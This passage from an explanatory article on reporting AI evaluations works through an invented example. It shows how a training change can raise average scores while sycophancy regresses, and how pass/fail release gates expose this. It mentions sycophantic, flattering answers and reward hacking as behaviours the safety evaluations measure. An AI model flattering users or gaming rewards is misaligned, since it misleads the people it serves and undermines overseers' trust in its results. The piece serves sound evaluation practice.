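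The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still refers to the NIST draft. It recommends measuring the components of a complex ability separately, and using the same criteria and graders when comparing versions of a model. Both practices make regressions easier to find. But the guide doesn't cover propensity evaluations or the interpretation of results, and the NIST draft also concentrates on capabilities. Tests of sycophancy therefore receive the least attention, even though averages can do the most harm there.

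According to the International Network, an appendix to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the measurements should be sound, they should apply outside the test, and other evaluators should be able to repeat them. These requirements apply to the evaluations themselves, so eight evaluations could meet all of them and still produce an average that hides a regression.

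### A model report for the invented suite

A report on the invented intervention could begin with this summary:

> The new training raised the mean score on eight evaluations by 6 points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 11.1). The score for avoiding sycophancy fell by 8 points (4.1 to 11.9), from 58% to 50%. That drop exceeds the 2-point margin set before training, so the model failed the release gate. The results come from one run with the new training and one without it.

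The table should contain every evaluation, including those with uninteresting results. The baseline scores here are invented, like the effects:

| Evaluation | Baseline | New model | Effect | 95% interval, these two models | 95% interval, training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 44% | 56% | +12 | +8.1 to +15.9 | +5.2 to +18.8 |
| Coding | 41% | 51% | +10 | +6.1 to +13.9 | +3.2 to +16.8 |
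| Science questions | 52% | 60% | +8 | +4.1 to +11.9 | +1.2 to +14.8 |
| Instruction following | 55% | 61% | +6 | +2.1 to +9.9 | −0.8 to +12.8 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 48% | 57% | +9 | +5.1 to +12.9 | +2.2 to +15.8 |
| Factual honesty | 50% | 57% | +7 | +3.1 to +10.9 | +0.2 to +13.8 |
| Avoiding reward hacking | 53% | 57% | +4 | +0.1 to +7.9 | −2.8 to +10.8 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 58% | 50% | −8 | −11.9 to −4.1 | −14.8 to −1.2 |

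The narrower intervals show how these two models compare, which is what matters for releasing this model. The wider intervals apply to claims about the training method, because they also allow for chance variation between training runs, assuming a standard deviation of 2 points. A real report should explain where the 2 points came from, such as repeat runs of an earlier recipe.

In the forest plot, the thick part of each line (=) is the narrower interval, and the thin ends (-) extend it to the wider one. The colons mark the 2-point margin, which applies only to the four critical evaluations.

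```
CAPABILITY                                |
  Mathematics                             |    ---====#====---    +12
  Coding                                  |  ---====#====---      +10
  Science questions                       |---====#====---        +8
  Instruction following                  -|-====#====---          +6
SAFETY (critical)                       : |
  Jailbreak resistance                  : | ---====#====---       +9
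  Factual honesty                       : |--====#====---         +7
  Avoiding reward hacking              -:-|===#====---            +4
  Avoiding sycophancy      ---====#====-:-|                       -8
Pooled effect                             |<====#====>            +6
95% prediction interval          [........|....................]  -9 to +21
                               -10        0        +10       +20
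```

The report should then state the result for each critical evaluation in words, since a reader may not work it out from the plot:

| Critical evaluation | This model | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | Passed | Passed |
| Factual honesty | Passed | Passed |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Passed | Undecided |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Failed | Regressed, but undecided whether by more than 2 points |

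Sycophantic answers rose from 42 to 50 in every 100, an increase of 19%. The report should give both figures and several typical examples, so readers can judge whether the new answers are mildly flattering or dangerous. It should also give both models' refusal rates on every evaluation, the number of versions the developer tried, and any evaluations the developer ran but left out, with reasons.

More training runs could resolve the two undecided results. If the developer trained five models with the intervention and five without, and the average effects stayed the same, the training method would pass on avoiding reward hacking (interval −0.6 to +8.6) and fail on avoiding sycophancy (interval −12.6 to −3.4).
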